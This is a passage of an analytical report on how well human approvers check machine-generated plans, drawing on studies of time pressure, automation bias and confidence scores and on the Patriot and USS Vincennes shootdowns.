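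The odds of calling the planner more often were twice as high in the rushed scenario as in the relaxed one (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42). If half of the participants were to call it at least once in the relaxed scenario, doubling the odds would raise that share to two-thirds. The interval allows for a share between about 54% and 77%, so the effect could be small or large.

Time pressure may not be the only reason for the increase. The rushed scenario had a shorter deadline and also required a second plan, and someone making two plans has more occasions to call for help. Boussemart and colleagues checked that participants behaved similarly in the first three and a half minutes of both scenarios. That makes it less likely that one set of missions was harder, but it does not separate the effect of the extra work from that of the shorter deadline.

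The participants' overall scores did not differ significantly between the scenarios. The researchers suggest that the pressure may have been too mild to do harm, or that the automated planner made up for it. The sample may also have been too small to reveal a loss. With 16 people measured twice, a standard test has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation, so the study could easily have missed a moderate loss.

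The participant with the best score in the rushed scenario trusted the planner and considered its plan good enough. After the new orders arrived, he ran the planner and changed the assignment of one pair of missiles. This satisficing approach scored higher than every attempt to do better by hand.

Some other participants refused to use the planner because they did not want to rely on an unfamiliar algorithm that the experimenters had described as less than optimal. They usually thought they could do better themselves. The researchers had the impression that the new orders disrupted these people most, but did not test this. Several participants said afterwards that they should have called the planner when the orders changed, but had been under too much pressure to think clearly. Time pressure can also stop people from using a machine that would help them.

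Students are a poor substitute for naval strike planners, who are trained officers and might react differently to a change of orders. The MIT participants were also still learning the software. They did better in the opening minutes of whichever scenario came second, and the researchers concluded that the training might have been too short. One participant's win does not show that his method usually works, and only a few people in a group of 16 may use it.

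This study could not have measured how often people catch rule-breaking plans, even with more participants, because the planner never broke the rules on equipment or warheads. Participants who accepted its plan might lose some points, but they would not send the wrong type of missile. A strike planner whose software sometimes assigned a missile that could not find its target would face a different decision.

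*Intent-driven LLM ensemble planning for flexible multi-robot manipulation* (2026) describes a newer system in which a person states a goal, language models draw up an ordered list of actions for several robots, and the robots start only after the person approves the whole list. In a small pilot with 14 goals, the process took an average of 198 seconds, compared with about 300 for planning by hand, and participants reported a low workload. But a checking model and a final filter removed format and consistency errors before the robots acted. Quick and easy approvals may mean that the plans were good, or that people checked them lightly. To find out which, an experimenter would have to plant bad plans and vary the time allowed.

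### More agreement with wrong answers

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) deliberately included bad AI advice, though in logic puzzles rather than plans. Participants played doctors treating sick aliens, using each alien's symptoms and a set of rules to work out which medicine to prescribe. The best medicine scored 1, an acceptable but inferior one 0.5, and a wrong one 0. The AI recommended these 60%, 20% and 20% of the time, respectively, so always following it would score 0.70 on average.

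Some participants had no help, some saw the AI's recommendation and a short explanation before answering, and some saw them only after giving an initial answer, which they could then change. The rest received a random mixture of these three conditions. The researchers measured overreliance, the share of wrong or inferior recommendations that matched the participant's final answer. Subtracting this figure from 100% gives the nearest equivalent to a catch rate.

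In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. The timed blocks had two timers, one for the whole block and one for the recommended maximum of 60 seconds per puzzle.

| Help from the AI | Seconds per puzzle, without and with timers | Overreliance, without and with timers | Score, without and with timers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63, 41 | – | 0.58, 0.59 |
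| Before answering | 48, 39 | 51%, 56% | 0.74, 0.72 |
| After an initial answer | 65, 56 | 37%, 42% | 0.75, 0.75 |
| Random mixture | 61, 44 | 59%, 65% | 0.70, 0.65 |

People without help worked about a third faster with the timers and scored no worse. The timers also only recommended a pace, which is milder pressure than a hard deadline, such as a power line that will overload at six o'clock.

Among people who saw the advice first, overreliance rose from 51% to 56%, which was not a statistically significant increase. One problem was that people who had worked with the timers kept hurrying after the timers disappeared. An approver may likewise keep checking quickly after a busy hour, when there is no longer any need.

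Swaroop and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which 316 people each worked for 20 minutes with or without timers. This time, people who saw the advice first overrelied on it significantly more under time pressure (p = 0.008). They also answered faster than people who saw the advice only after giving an initial answer. Average scores were similar for all kinds of AI help, so people who saw the advice first saved time without a measurable loss of accuracy.

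Overreliance can rise without changing people's scores, because following the machine also helps them when it is right. An approver's average accuracy could therefore look good while the approver catches a smaller share of the machine's bad plans. Asking people for their own answer before they see the machine's works a little like a forced pause, but it is harder to arrange for plans. A strike planner can't draw up a complete course of action before looking at each of the ten that the machine proposes.

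People also differed in how much they overrelied on the AI, and those who did so more in the first half of each experiment tended to do so in the second. In an exploratory analysis of people who received the mixture of help, the half of the people who overrelied less did better than both people without help and the AI alone, but the other half did not. The same deadline may therefore harm some approvers' checking much more than others'.

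People who use a system's advice more do not always accept more of its errors. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025), people relied more on a simulated facial recognition system under greater time pressure. When the system was wrong, their accuracy fell by 44.4% from their initial answers under high pressure, 45.3% under medium pressure and 31.1% under low pressure. These differences were not statistically significant, but the system made only two errors at each level of pressure, too few to establish whether time pressure changed the effect of errors on accuracy. The researchers kept errors rare to match the accuracy of modern systems, but rare errors make catch rates much harder to measure.

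### Pathologists with a ten-second countdown

Medical studies can test experienced professionals on familiar work. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) recruited 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists and most with over 15 years' experience. Each participant estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, they estimated the same 20 again with an AI's figure on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

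The researchers measured reliance as the share of the gap between a pathologist's first estimate and the AI's that the second estimate closed. A value of 0 means the pathologist ignored the AI, and 1 means they adopted its figure. If the first estimate was 20%, the AI gave 40% and the second estimate was 30%, reliance would be 0.5. Mean reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.017).

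Reliance on the AI rose by about 0.06 under time pressure, a small shift that would move the second estimate in the example from 29.6% to 30.8%. More experienced people relied less on the AI, and each step up a four-step scale of experience went with a fall of about the same size.

Part of the rise in measured reliance may come from inconsistent estimates. People asked to estimate a percentage twice, weeks apart, often give two different answers even without advice. The measure counts that difference as reliance, even if the second answer moves away from the AI's. Hurried estimates are probably less consistent, which could raise measured reliance. In a separate statistical model that accounts for the direction of the change, the AI's figure also had more weight under time pressure (0.48 instead of 0.41), but less consistent first estimates could affect that result too.

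Rosbach and colleagues also counted how often someone switched from a right answer to a wrong one in line with the AI. They counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, a threshold for a type of DNA test. These switches occurred in 19 of 280 estimates without the countdown and 19 of 280 with it, or about 7% each time. Both totals include images on which the AI was right, so 7% is not the share of wrong advice that people accepted.

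In those cases, the average distance from the true percentage rose from 19 points to 28 under the countdown. Each group had just 19 cases, with wide variation among them, so this is only weak evidence that time pressure makes bad advice more damaging.

The AI still improved the estimates overall. It reduced the average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without time pressure and from 15.3 to 12.2 under the countdown, so rushed pathologists with the AI did slightly better than unhurried pathologists without it. But the advice did net harm at the 25% threshold, where a decision depends on the estimate. Pathologists who moved to the AI's side of the threshold went from correct to wrong 38 times and from wrong to correct only 29 times.

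Most of the study's participants were specialists doing a familiar task, and their reliance on the machine probably rose a little when they were rushed. This is some evidence that the effect isn't limited to novices. Other experts may shift in the same direction, but there is less reason to expect a shift of the same size. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied less on automation when time was short.

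Estimating a percentage also differs from approving a plan. A pathologist can move halfway towards the AI's figure, which often cancels some of the error in the two estimates, but a grid operator usually can't carry out half of Plan A and half of Plan B. A plan may also have faults that the display doesn't show and that an approver couldn't find in ten seconds. Even in medicine, a countdown is an imperfect model of time pressure, which the researchers note usually comes from having too many cases. A long queue, unlike a fixed countdown for each plan, lets an approver choose which plans to study longer.

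### When leaning on the machine helps and when it harms

Relying on the machine improves the immediate result when it is more likely to be right than the approver would be in the time left. The missile planners had ninety seconds to rebuild a plan, and the automated planner could produce a valid one at once, so it was sensible to accept that plan and spend the time improving one pair. The case for relying on the machine is strongest when a separate test has already ruled out the most dangerous faults and doing nothing would also cause harm, as with the overloaded line.

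A machine can plan better than a rushed person and still need checking. Suppose 90% of its plans are sound, compared with 70% of those the person would make alone. Over 1,000 decisions, accepting every machine plan gives 900 sound plans instead of 700, but also lets through all 100 bad ones. That may be acceptable if a bad plan wastes some fuel, but not if the organisation relies on the approver to prevent unlawful strikes.

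Relying on the machine does the most harm when the event that creates the deadline also makes the machine less reliable. A storm can leave a grid operator with minutes to act and also make the demand forecast wrong. When orders change suddenly, a strike planner's software can still be optimising for the old priorities.

Suppose an approver catches 60% of flawed plans on calm days and 20% on rushed days. Of 1,000 plans, 900 arrive on calm days and 100 on rushed days, and 38 are flawed. If flaws are equally common on both kinds of day, the approver misses about 17 of the 38. But if 18 of the flawed plans arrive on calm days and 20 on rushed days, the approver misses about 23. The overall catch rate falls from 56% to 39%, even though the number of flawed plans and the catch rate on each kind of day stay the same.

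An organisation that tested this approver only on calm days would expect the approver to miss about 15 flawed plans. To find out about the other eight misses, it would also have to plant faults in rushed plans, preferably faults that a storm or a change of orders could plausibly cause.

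## What can approvers miss when the machine chooses what they see?

A grid operator with a whole afternoon to study three switching plans could still approve a bad one. Extra time helps only with faults that the available information can reveal, and the software that makes the plans often supplies most of that information too. It may leave out a better plan, or rely on an assumption that it doesn't display. The operator's checks may also depend on the same data as the plan.

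### Three faults that a careful operator could miss

Suppose a nearby wind farm would agree to cut its output for an hour, which would bring the line down to 90% of its rating within ten minutes and let every town keep its second supply. The software only generates plans that use circuit breakers, so this option never appears. The operator learns that Plan A's breaker is sticking and that Plan C would take too long, and approves Plan B, which leaves the town with a single supply. Although every figure on the screen was correct, Plan B was a bad plan because a competent reviewer who knew about the wind farm would have refused it.

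*The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026), by a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, describes the military version of this problem and distinguishes it from automation bias. A commander with automation bias sees several possible targets and gives too much weight to the one the machine recommends. In the triage trap, the software removes the other targets before the commander sees them. Being more sceptical about the recommendation helps with automation bias, but it doesn't bring back the removed targets.

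Talbert took part in a training exercise in which an AI system searched hotel camera feeds for a particular person. The person left by a side exit with their head lowered and in a simple disguise, and the system ranked that camera's feed lower. After another sensor suggested that the person had left the building, an analyst rewound the footage and recognised their uneven walk. One anecdote can't show how often this happens, but here the analyst needed a clue from outside the ranking to know that anything was missing.

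Even when the right plan is on the screen, an approver can miss a faulty assumption behind it. Plan A lowers the load to 98% of the line's rating, but that rating may depend on the weather, because wind cools an overhead line and lets it carry more power. If the software assumed a breeze and the air turns still, the rating might fall by 5%. The same load would then be 98/0.95, or about 103%, of the new rating. An operator who checked the original calculation would find no mistake. To catch the problem, the operator would have to ask what wind speed the software assumed, and nothing on the screen prompts that question.

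Suppose the operator distrusts Plan A and runs a simulation, which also gives 98%. The network diagram on the control-room wall agrees with the simulation. But a crew opened a switch by hand yesterday, and nobody updated the database that feeds the planning software, the simulation and the diagram. The three displays therefore give the operator only one source of evidence. If there was already a 5% chance that the database was wrong about the switch, the agreement between the displays doesn't lower it. A call to the crew could, because the crew knows the position of the switch without consulting the database.

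### Airline pilots and a storm over Texas

*Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) tested how a machine's suggestions affect the way professionals look for a plan. The participants were 30 pilots from eight major airlines, with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Each pilot used one of three versions of a planning tool to reroute flights that had run into bad weather.

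In the sketching version, pilots drew their own routes on a map and the computer worked out the fuel and arrival time. In the second version, they could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within those limits. The third version had the same tools, but the computer suggested a route as soon as it detected a problem. Ten pilots used each version, and all worked through the same four cases.

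In the third case, a summer flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the computer treated the weather forecast as certain and automatically suggested an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms. Storms in Texas are volatile, and these two could have merged and closed the gap, so a route to the west was better. The table compares this case with the first one, in which the computer's suggestion was reasonable.

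| Version of the tool | Chose the computer's route, first case | Chose the poor eastern route, third case | Explored more than one direction in detail, third case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketching only | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Suggestion on request | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Automatic suggestion | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

In the first case, the suggestions clearly narrowed the search. Four of the ten sketching pilots worked out routes on both sides of the storm, but none of the other 20 did. Six sketching pilots also chose a wider detour than the computer's in case the forecast was wrong.

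Pilots in all three groups had looked at much the same weather information, but the sketching pilots had to choose each leg of the route separately. At one point they zoomed in to decide whether to turn towards the destination or stay north for longer, and saw how close the earlier turn would take them to the storm. Most of the others looked at the computer's complete route on a national map and decided it was fine. They could have zoomed in too, but approving a finished route gave them no reason to.

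The researchers hadn't foreseen this either. They had predicted that suggestions would make pilots think less about uncertainty, but they expected this effect to matter in the third case and didn't notice that it applied to the first.

The pilots who accepted the bad route in the third case did more than obey the computer. Nine of the ten who received the automatic suggestion explored more than one direction, more than in either of the other groups. Several worked out a western route but rejected it for a single flaw, a forecast of moderate turbulence in the last third of the flight. They had no third route in mind, so they went back to the computer's eastern route without asking what would happen there if the forecast was wrong. One of them said afterwards that he preferred the western route to the one he had chosen.

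This is satisficing, or settling for a good-enough option, with an uneven standard. The approvers used the computer's suggestion unless they found something better, but they held the alternative to a test they had not applied to the suggestion.

Smith, McCoy and colleagues describe the same 30 pilots in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning* and write that one design caused four times as many of them to accept a poor plan. That ratio compares four pilots in one group of ten with one pilot in another. If the design made no difference, a gap at least that large would still appear about 30% of the time. The differences in the first case are much less likely to be due to chance, but every route pilots chose in that case was acceptable. The experiment is therefore good evidence that suggestions change how people search, but weaker evidence about how many more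 bad plans people accept because of them.

The team repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, report on both groups and conclude that an early suggestion can affect how people assess the situation as well as how they compare the alternatives. If so, telling approvers to think carefully about their options after reading the machine's plan may not be enough, because the plan may already have affected what they think the problem is.

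The size of the effect probably depends on the task. In the fourth case, pilots had to get past a single storm and had only a few sensible routes. Seven of the ten pilots with the automatic suggestion took the computer's route, compared with five in each of the other groups, which is too small a difference to mean much. A grid operator with two breakers to consider may lose little by seeing a suggestion first, but one with twenty has far more plans to overlook.

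### Wrong information and wrong recommendations

A machine can give a person facts to use in a decision, or it can recommend a decision. *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007) compared the effects of mistakes in each kind of help. Eighteen people made targeting decisions in a simulation, sometimes with automation that organised the information and sometimes with one of three kinds that supported the decision.

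When the automation was usually reliable, its occasional mistakes reduced people's accuracy more if it supported the decision than if it only organised information. When it was less reliable, both kinds of mistake did harm. The researchers recommended that designers who can't guarantee reliable decisions help users with information instead, or let them inspect the raw data.

A likely reason is that a person who receives only information still has to work out what to do, and may notice an inconsistency while doing so. If the software gives a strike planner the wrong position for a tanker, the planner may find, when drawing up the refuelling schedule, that the aircraft can't reach it in time. A finished COA already includes a refuelling schedule, so the planner can approve it without doing that work. The advantage disappears if the wrong information looks consistent with everything else, because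 the planner's own schedule will contain the same mistake. A simulation with eighteen people can't establish how large the difference would be for trained staff.

The same distinction appears in medicine. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), a research review focused on health care, lists giving information instead of a recommendation among the design choices that can reduce automation bias.

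People may not use the raw evidence even when it is on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms shown alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. No group received information without a recommendation, so the study can't show whether that would have helped.

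### When advice is hard to check

*Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) found automation bias, or over-reliance on machines, in people who had only one task, typically when they were diagnosing a problem instead of monitoring a system, and when the machine's advice was hard to check. Researchers had long thought that this bias occurred only when people had several tasks to do at once. Lyell and Coiera reviewed 40 studies, selected from 890 papers, and rated each task for verification complexity, or how demanding it was to check whether the machine was right.

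This suggests that freeing an approver from other tasks won't be enough if the plan is hard to check. To check Plan A properly, the operator has to combine the shift log, the wind forecast, the demand forecast and the state of the neighbouring lines. Each source may look fine on its own. Air Force planners have had the same difficulty with machine-made plans that contain subtle errors.

The review shows an association between difficulty and error, but the studies behind it varied a great deal, and few reported whether the bias was statistically significant compared with people working without the machine. In a later experiment, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants prescribed medicines with software that sometimes gave wrong alerts or failed to give one. Depending on the conditions, between 52% and 66% of participants acted on a wrong alert. The researchers had expected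 more complex prescribing tasks to affect automation bias, but they found no effect. The two findings may be compatible, because complex prescriptions aren't necessarily the ones whose alerts are hardest to check, but the size of the effect of difficulty remains uncertain.

In *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019) recorded when participants opened drug references that could show whether a prescription was safe. Fewer participants opened the relevant reference when the software gave wrong advice than when they had no software. Participants who spent a smaller share of their time on the references also made more errors.

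Those participants could open a separate source of evidence whenever they liked. Similarly, control room operators might keep their telephone line to the maintenance crew but call less often once planning software is installed. A list of the sources available to approvers would then overstate how much independent evidence they use.

### Why a confidence score is not evidence

Software often attaches a confidence score to its advice, such as "90% confident" beside Plan A. Statisticians call such scores calibrated if they match the results, so that 90% of plans scored at 90% turn out to be sound. Even a calibrated score can be badly wrong for the kind of plan the approver is reviewing.

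Suppose the grid software gives 1,000 plans a score of 90%. Of these, 900 involve substations with accurate records, and 855 of those plans (95%) are sound. The other 100 involve recently rebuilt substations with outdated records, and only 45 of those plans are sound. Since 900 of the 1,000 plans are sound, the score is perfectly calibrated. But an operator reviewing a plan for a rebuilt substation sees 90% when the true figure is 45%.

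If software can't detect that its records are out of date, it can't lower the score to allow for it. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes the same danger in medicine. A usually reliable system may confidently predict a low risk of cancer even when the case is unlike those it was trained on. A busy clinician may then stop considering alternatives.

A score can also lead an approver to count the same evidence twice. An operator who knows that the software is right 90% of the time already trusts its recommendations to that degree, so a score of 90% on every plan gives the operator no new information.

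A confidence score is useful when it varies and when plans with lower scores fail more often. The operator could then spend more time on a plan with a score of 60% than on one with 95%. Goddard and colleagues say that keeping the displayed confidence up to date can reduce automation bias. Talbert argues that people shift their judgments towards the machine's when they see a score. Both could be right, because a score can help someone decide where to look and still have too much influence on what they conclude.

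Confident wording may have a similar influence. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that fluent text from a language model could convey more confidence than the advice deserves, although none of the studies it reviewed tested this directly.

A score of 90% gives the operator nothing to compare with other facts. But an operator who learns that the breaker in Plan A last moved in March, and only at the third attempt, can ask the crew whether they have repaired it, and knows which step of the plan will fail if they haven't. Accurate explanations of a plan could supply such details.

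### Ten plans built on one map

An approver who sees several plans may feel safer than one who sees a single plan. Suppose the strike planner's software builds ten plans from the same map of enemy air defences. There is a 10% chance that the map omits a missile battery covering every approach to the targets, in which case all ten plans will fail. Suppose also that nothing else can go wrong.

There is a 10% chance that the planner has no sound plan to choose, whether there is one plan or ten based on the same map. If each of the ten plans came from its own map, and the errors in the maps were independent, the chance that all ten would fail would be 0.1<sup>10</sup>, or one in ten billion. Someone who mistook the ten plans for independent ones would think the planner was almost certain to have a sound option.

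Real plans also have faults of their own, and extra options do help with those. Suppose each plan has an independent 20% chance of such a fault, for example a refuelling schedule that doesn't work. A single plan is then unsound 28% of the time (1 − 0.9 × 0.8). With ten plans from one map, the chance that none is sound falls to just over 10%, and adding more plans from that map can't bring it below 10%. With one plan from each of two independent maps, the chance is lower, at 0.28<sup>2</sup>, or about 7.8%. In practice, both maps may rely on the same satellite pictures, which would reduce the benefit.

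These figures describe whether a sound plan is available, but the planner still has to recognise it. A planner comparing ten COAs will notice that one needs more tankers and another arrives later. The comparison won't reveal the missing battery, because all ten treat its location as safe. If several of them fly past that location, the planner may even take their agreement as confirmation that it is safe.

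A mistake shared by every option can harm some options less than others. In the Texas case, treating the forecast as certain was risky mainly because the eastern route ran so close to severe storms. An error in the forecast would have mattered less on a western route, even one that the same computer produced from the same forecast. Extra options therefore give some protection if they depend on the doubtful assumption to different degrees. For the grid operator, Plan B would be much safer than Plan A on a warm, still evening because it leaves 15 points of margin instead of two.

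Layton and colleagues suggested that the computer could show its best route on each side of a storm, which would make pilots look at the weather to choose. They also warned that pilots might fixate on the computer's set of routes and fail to notice that it left out a better one or included a poor one.

### Would approvers see more if the machine showed them everything?

A designer could object that software is supposed to leave information out. Nobody can read a million combinations of breakers, and an operator who tried to read every log entry and sensor reading would probably miss more than an operator who saw a good selection.

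The flight-planning experiment provides good evidence for this objection. In its second case, tailwinds made it better to pass north of a storm. Nineteen of the other 20 pilots went north, but four of the ten sketching pilots went south, which used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Three sketching pilots never opened the wind display. In the Texas case, one sketching pilot flew all the way around the storm and used 24% more fuel than the sensible western route needed. Some pilots in that case planned the start of the flight using the forecast weather instead of the current weather, apparently without realising which was on the screen. The prescribing experiment also found far fewer errors when the software's alerts were correct.

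Airlines have since adopted tools that filter information and suggest routes. According to the magazine Aerospace America, software called Flyways gathers data that dispatchers at Alaska Airlines used to look for on several websites, and alerts them to possible improvements while they plan a route. Dispatchers accepted 32% of its suggestions during a six-month trial that began in mid-2020. That figure alone doesn't show whether the rejected suggestions were bad.

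The objection is right about the volume of information, but it depends on the filter keeping what the approver needs to find the machine's mistakes. Suppose the shift log has 60 entries, one of which reveals a fault in the plan. The operator has ten minutes and needs 30 seconds per entry, so reading 20 entries at random gives a one-in-three chance of finding the right one. A filter picks ten entries that include the right one 80% of the time. Even if the operator reads only those ten, which takes five minutes, the filter is far better than no filter.

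But the filter and the planning software may use the same database. If the plan is bad because the database lists a breaker under the wrong name, the filter may not connect the log entry with the plan. Suppose it includes the right entry in only 10% of such cases. An operator who relies on the filter is then less likely to find the fault than one who reads entries at random. In a test on all important log entries, the filter could still include close to 80% of them, because most have nothing to do with database errors.

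The operator could spend the other five minutes reading ten of the 50 entries that the filter left out. That raises the chance of finding the fault from 80% to 84% in ordinary cases, and from 10% to 28% when the filter makes the same mistake as the planner. The operator can do this only if the software lets them open the hidden entries.

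## Do approvers trust the machine too much or too little?

An approver who has all the relevant evidence still has to decide how much to trust the machine. Trusting it too much or too little can lead the approver to accept bad plans or reject good ones, respectively. In 2003, US missile crews shot down two friendly aircraft that their computers had classified as enemy missiles. In 1988, the crew of a US warship shot down an airliner although the ship's computers held correct data about its flight. These crews were judging single aircraft rather than plans, but official inquiries recorded what the machines showed and how the crews responded.

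### Patriot crews and friendly aircraft

Patriot is a US Army air-defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them and fires missiles at threats. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew.

The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when the Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed a missile coming straight at them. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, got no reply, and fired.

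The British board of inquiry found that the computer's criteria were very broad, because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and that the Tornado's descent happened to fit them. The aircraft's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that gave the aircrew no warning. The battery lacked the codes for a second IFF mode, and its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery crew could not see the wider airspace. The board thought that if the battery crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. FlightGlobal, citing a US Central Command report, reports that the operators were newly trained, were monitoring up to 50 tracks, and belonged to a unit that had successfully engaged an Iraqi missile the day before.

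In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) argues that unwarranted trust in the system played a large part in both shootdowns. He studied them for the Army Research Laboratory at the request of a general who was worried about operators' "absolute trust in automation". Tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but the operators' training didn't cover this. Patriot units had a culture of reacting quickly, engaging early and trusting the system without question. Hawley warns against blaming the operators too much, since in one sense they did what the Army had trained them to do.

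The British board listed eight contributory factors, and trust in the system was part of only one. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, agreed that the Army had trained operators to trust Patriot's software, but wrote that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes. It is also unclear what a more sceptical crew should have done. The crew's one independent check, the IFF query, gave no sign that the computer was wrong. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, but could have killed the Patriot crew if the missile had been real. The evidence of excessive trust is therefore stronger for the Army than for the crew.

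The misclassification rate also depends heavily on the denominator. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights in 30 days, so the two aircraft were about one flight in 20,000. But Hawley counts only 11 engagements by US Patriot units, nine of them against real missiles, so 18% were against friendly aircraft. If real threats are rare enough, a machine can classify nearly every object correctly and still be wrong about many of those it classifies as threats. Neither figure measures how often crews catch the machine's errors, because both omit misclassifications that crews noticed in time.

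### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later, the ship shot the plane down with missiles, killing all of the roughly 290 people on board.

The USS Vincennes had Aegis, a combat system that combines radar tracks with other data. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compared recordings from the ship's computers with what the crew remembered. The recordings showed that the airliner had climbed steadily inside its assigned air corridor, but the crew believed it was an Iranian F-14 fighter diving towards them.

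The belief began when an operator who had selected the airliner's track received a military IFF code that the crew associated with F-14s. The range setting on his equipment did not follow the track automatically and had stayed on the airport for almost 90 seconds, so the code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground there. The airliner sent a different code throughout, of a type any aircraft can use.

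In the last minute before the launch, another operator reported that the aircraft was descending, although his own display would have shown it climbing. The ship's chief air-warfare adviser passed the report to the captain, Will Rogers, without looking at the display in front of him. Rogers was concentrating on the gunboats, and his large screens could not show altitude in real time. He made the decision about three minutes and 40 seconds after first hearing of a possible air threat.

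After consulting a psychiatrist and a physiologist, the investigators concluded that the second operator may have unconsciously distorted the data to fit what he already believed, which they called "scenario fulfillment". The mistake persisted for a while after the attack. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, first told the public that the aircraft was diving and outside its normal corridor. The ship's report after the attack had also described a descent, which is a good reason to compare people's accounts with recordings.

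Senior officers disagreed about how much the false report mattered. The investigation said Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in the ship's system. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Crowe thought that unlikely, because the aircraft had come from a military airfield, was heading for the ship and had not answered warnings.

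Sources also disagree about what Aegis told the crew. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) uses the case as an example of the harm algorithm aversion can do, and states that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its output. But Crowe wrote in 1988 that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft, which remained a matter for human judgment. The investigation supports a narrower claim, that Aegis had the correct altitude and IFF code for the aircraft while the crew acted on wrong reports of both.

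Nobody on the Vincennes overruled a recommendation, and "too little trust" describes only part of what happened. Within a few minutes, the crew trusted one piece of equipment too much when it showed a stray military code, and paid too little attention to another that showed the aircraft climbing.

The two cases also suggest opposite remedies. The Defense Science Board wanted Patriot operators to have more control over the system's major actions, but people on the Vincennes already had that control and introduced the errors themselves. Neither case shows which kind of error is more common, because official inquiries follow disasters and rarely examine the times when an approver correctly accepted or rejected the machine's output.

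### An experiment with cadets and civilians

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn first ran their experiment on the general public. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), they surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants compared an aircraft's wings and tail with a guide and said whether the aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they identified ten aircraft, five easier and five harder. They had either 10 or 7 seconds for each, and the pictures hid some of the features.

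In most rounds, participants then received advice and could change their answer. The supposed source was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing and training. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

People switched more often when the adviser had been extensively tested and trained. The human analyst persuaded people more often than the algorithm when both were well tested, but less often when both were still in training. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may expect even a partly trained algorithm to make fewer mistakes than a partly trained analyst. These results show no simple preference for or against machines.

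In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same experiment to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Their analysis of errors covers only the easier rounds with AI advice, because participants could not see enough in the harder rounds to verify the answer.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Civilians |
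|---|---|---|
| Rounds analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch to right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of switching when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The rates in the last row come from a statistical model. They are about twice as high as those in the second row because they exclude rounds with correct advice, where nobody could follow wrong advice. The 3.9% and 9.0% do include rounds with correct advice, as the number of rounds analysed shows. With 702 civilians, five easier rounds each and AI advice in about 45% of rounds, there should be roughly 1,580 rounds with advice, close to the 1,592 in the table.

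If the advice was wrong in half of the rounds, civilians switched to the wrong advice in about 18.0% of those rounds (143 of about 796), and cadets in about 7.8% (20 of about 258). The statistical model also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI, which changes the estimates slightly. Its 95% confidence intervals are 15.0% to 21.3% for civilians and 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets. These rates are the better measure of how often wrong advice changed someone's answer.

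### Why 45% is not a measure of distrust

Kahn and colleagues describe failures to switch to correct advice as "algorithm aversion", and conclude that both groups were more likely to discount correct advice than to accept incorrect advice. The counts don't support that conclusion. If the advice was right in about 796 of the civilians' rounds, they failed to switch in 718 of those, or 90%. If they had started with the wrong answer in all 718, at least 90% of their first answers would have been wrong, on a task where guessing is right half the time, so in most of those rounds they must have been right already and had no reason to switch.

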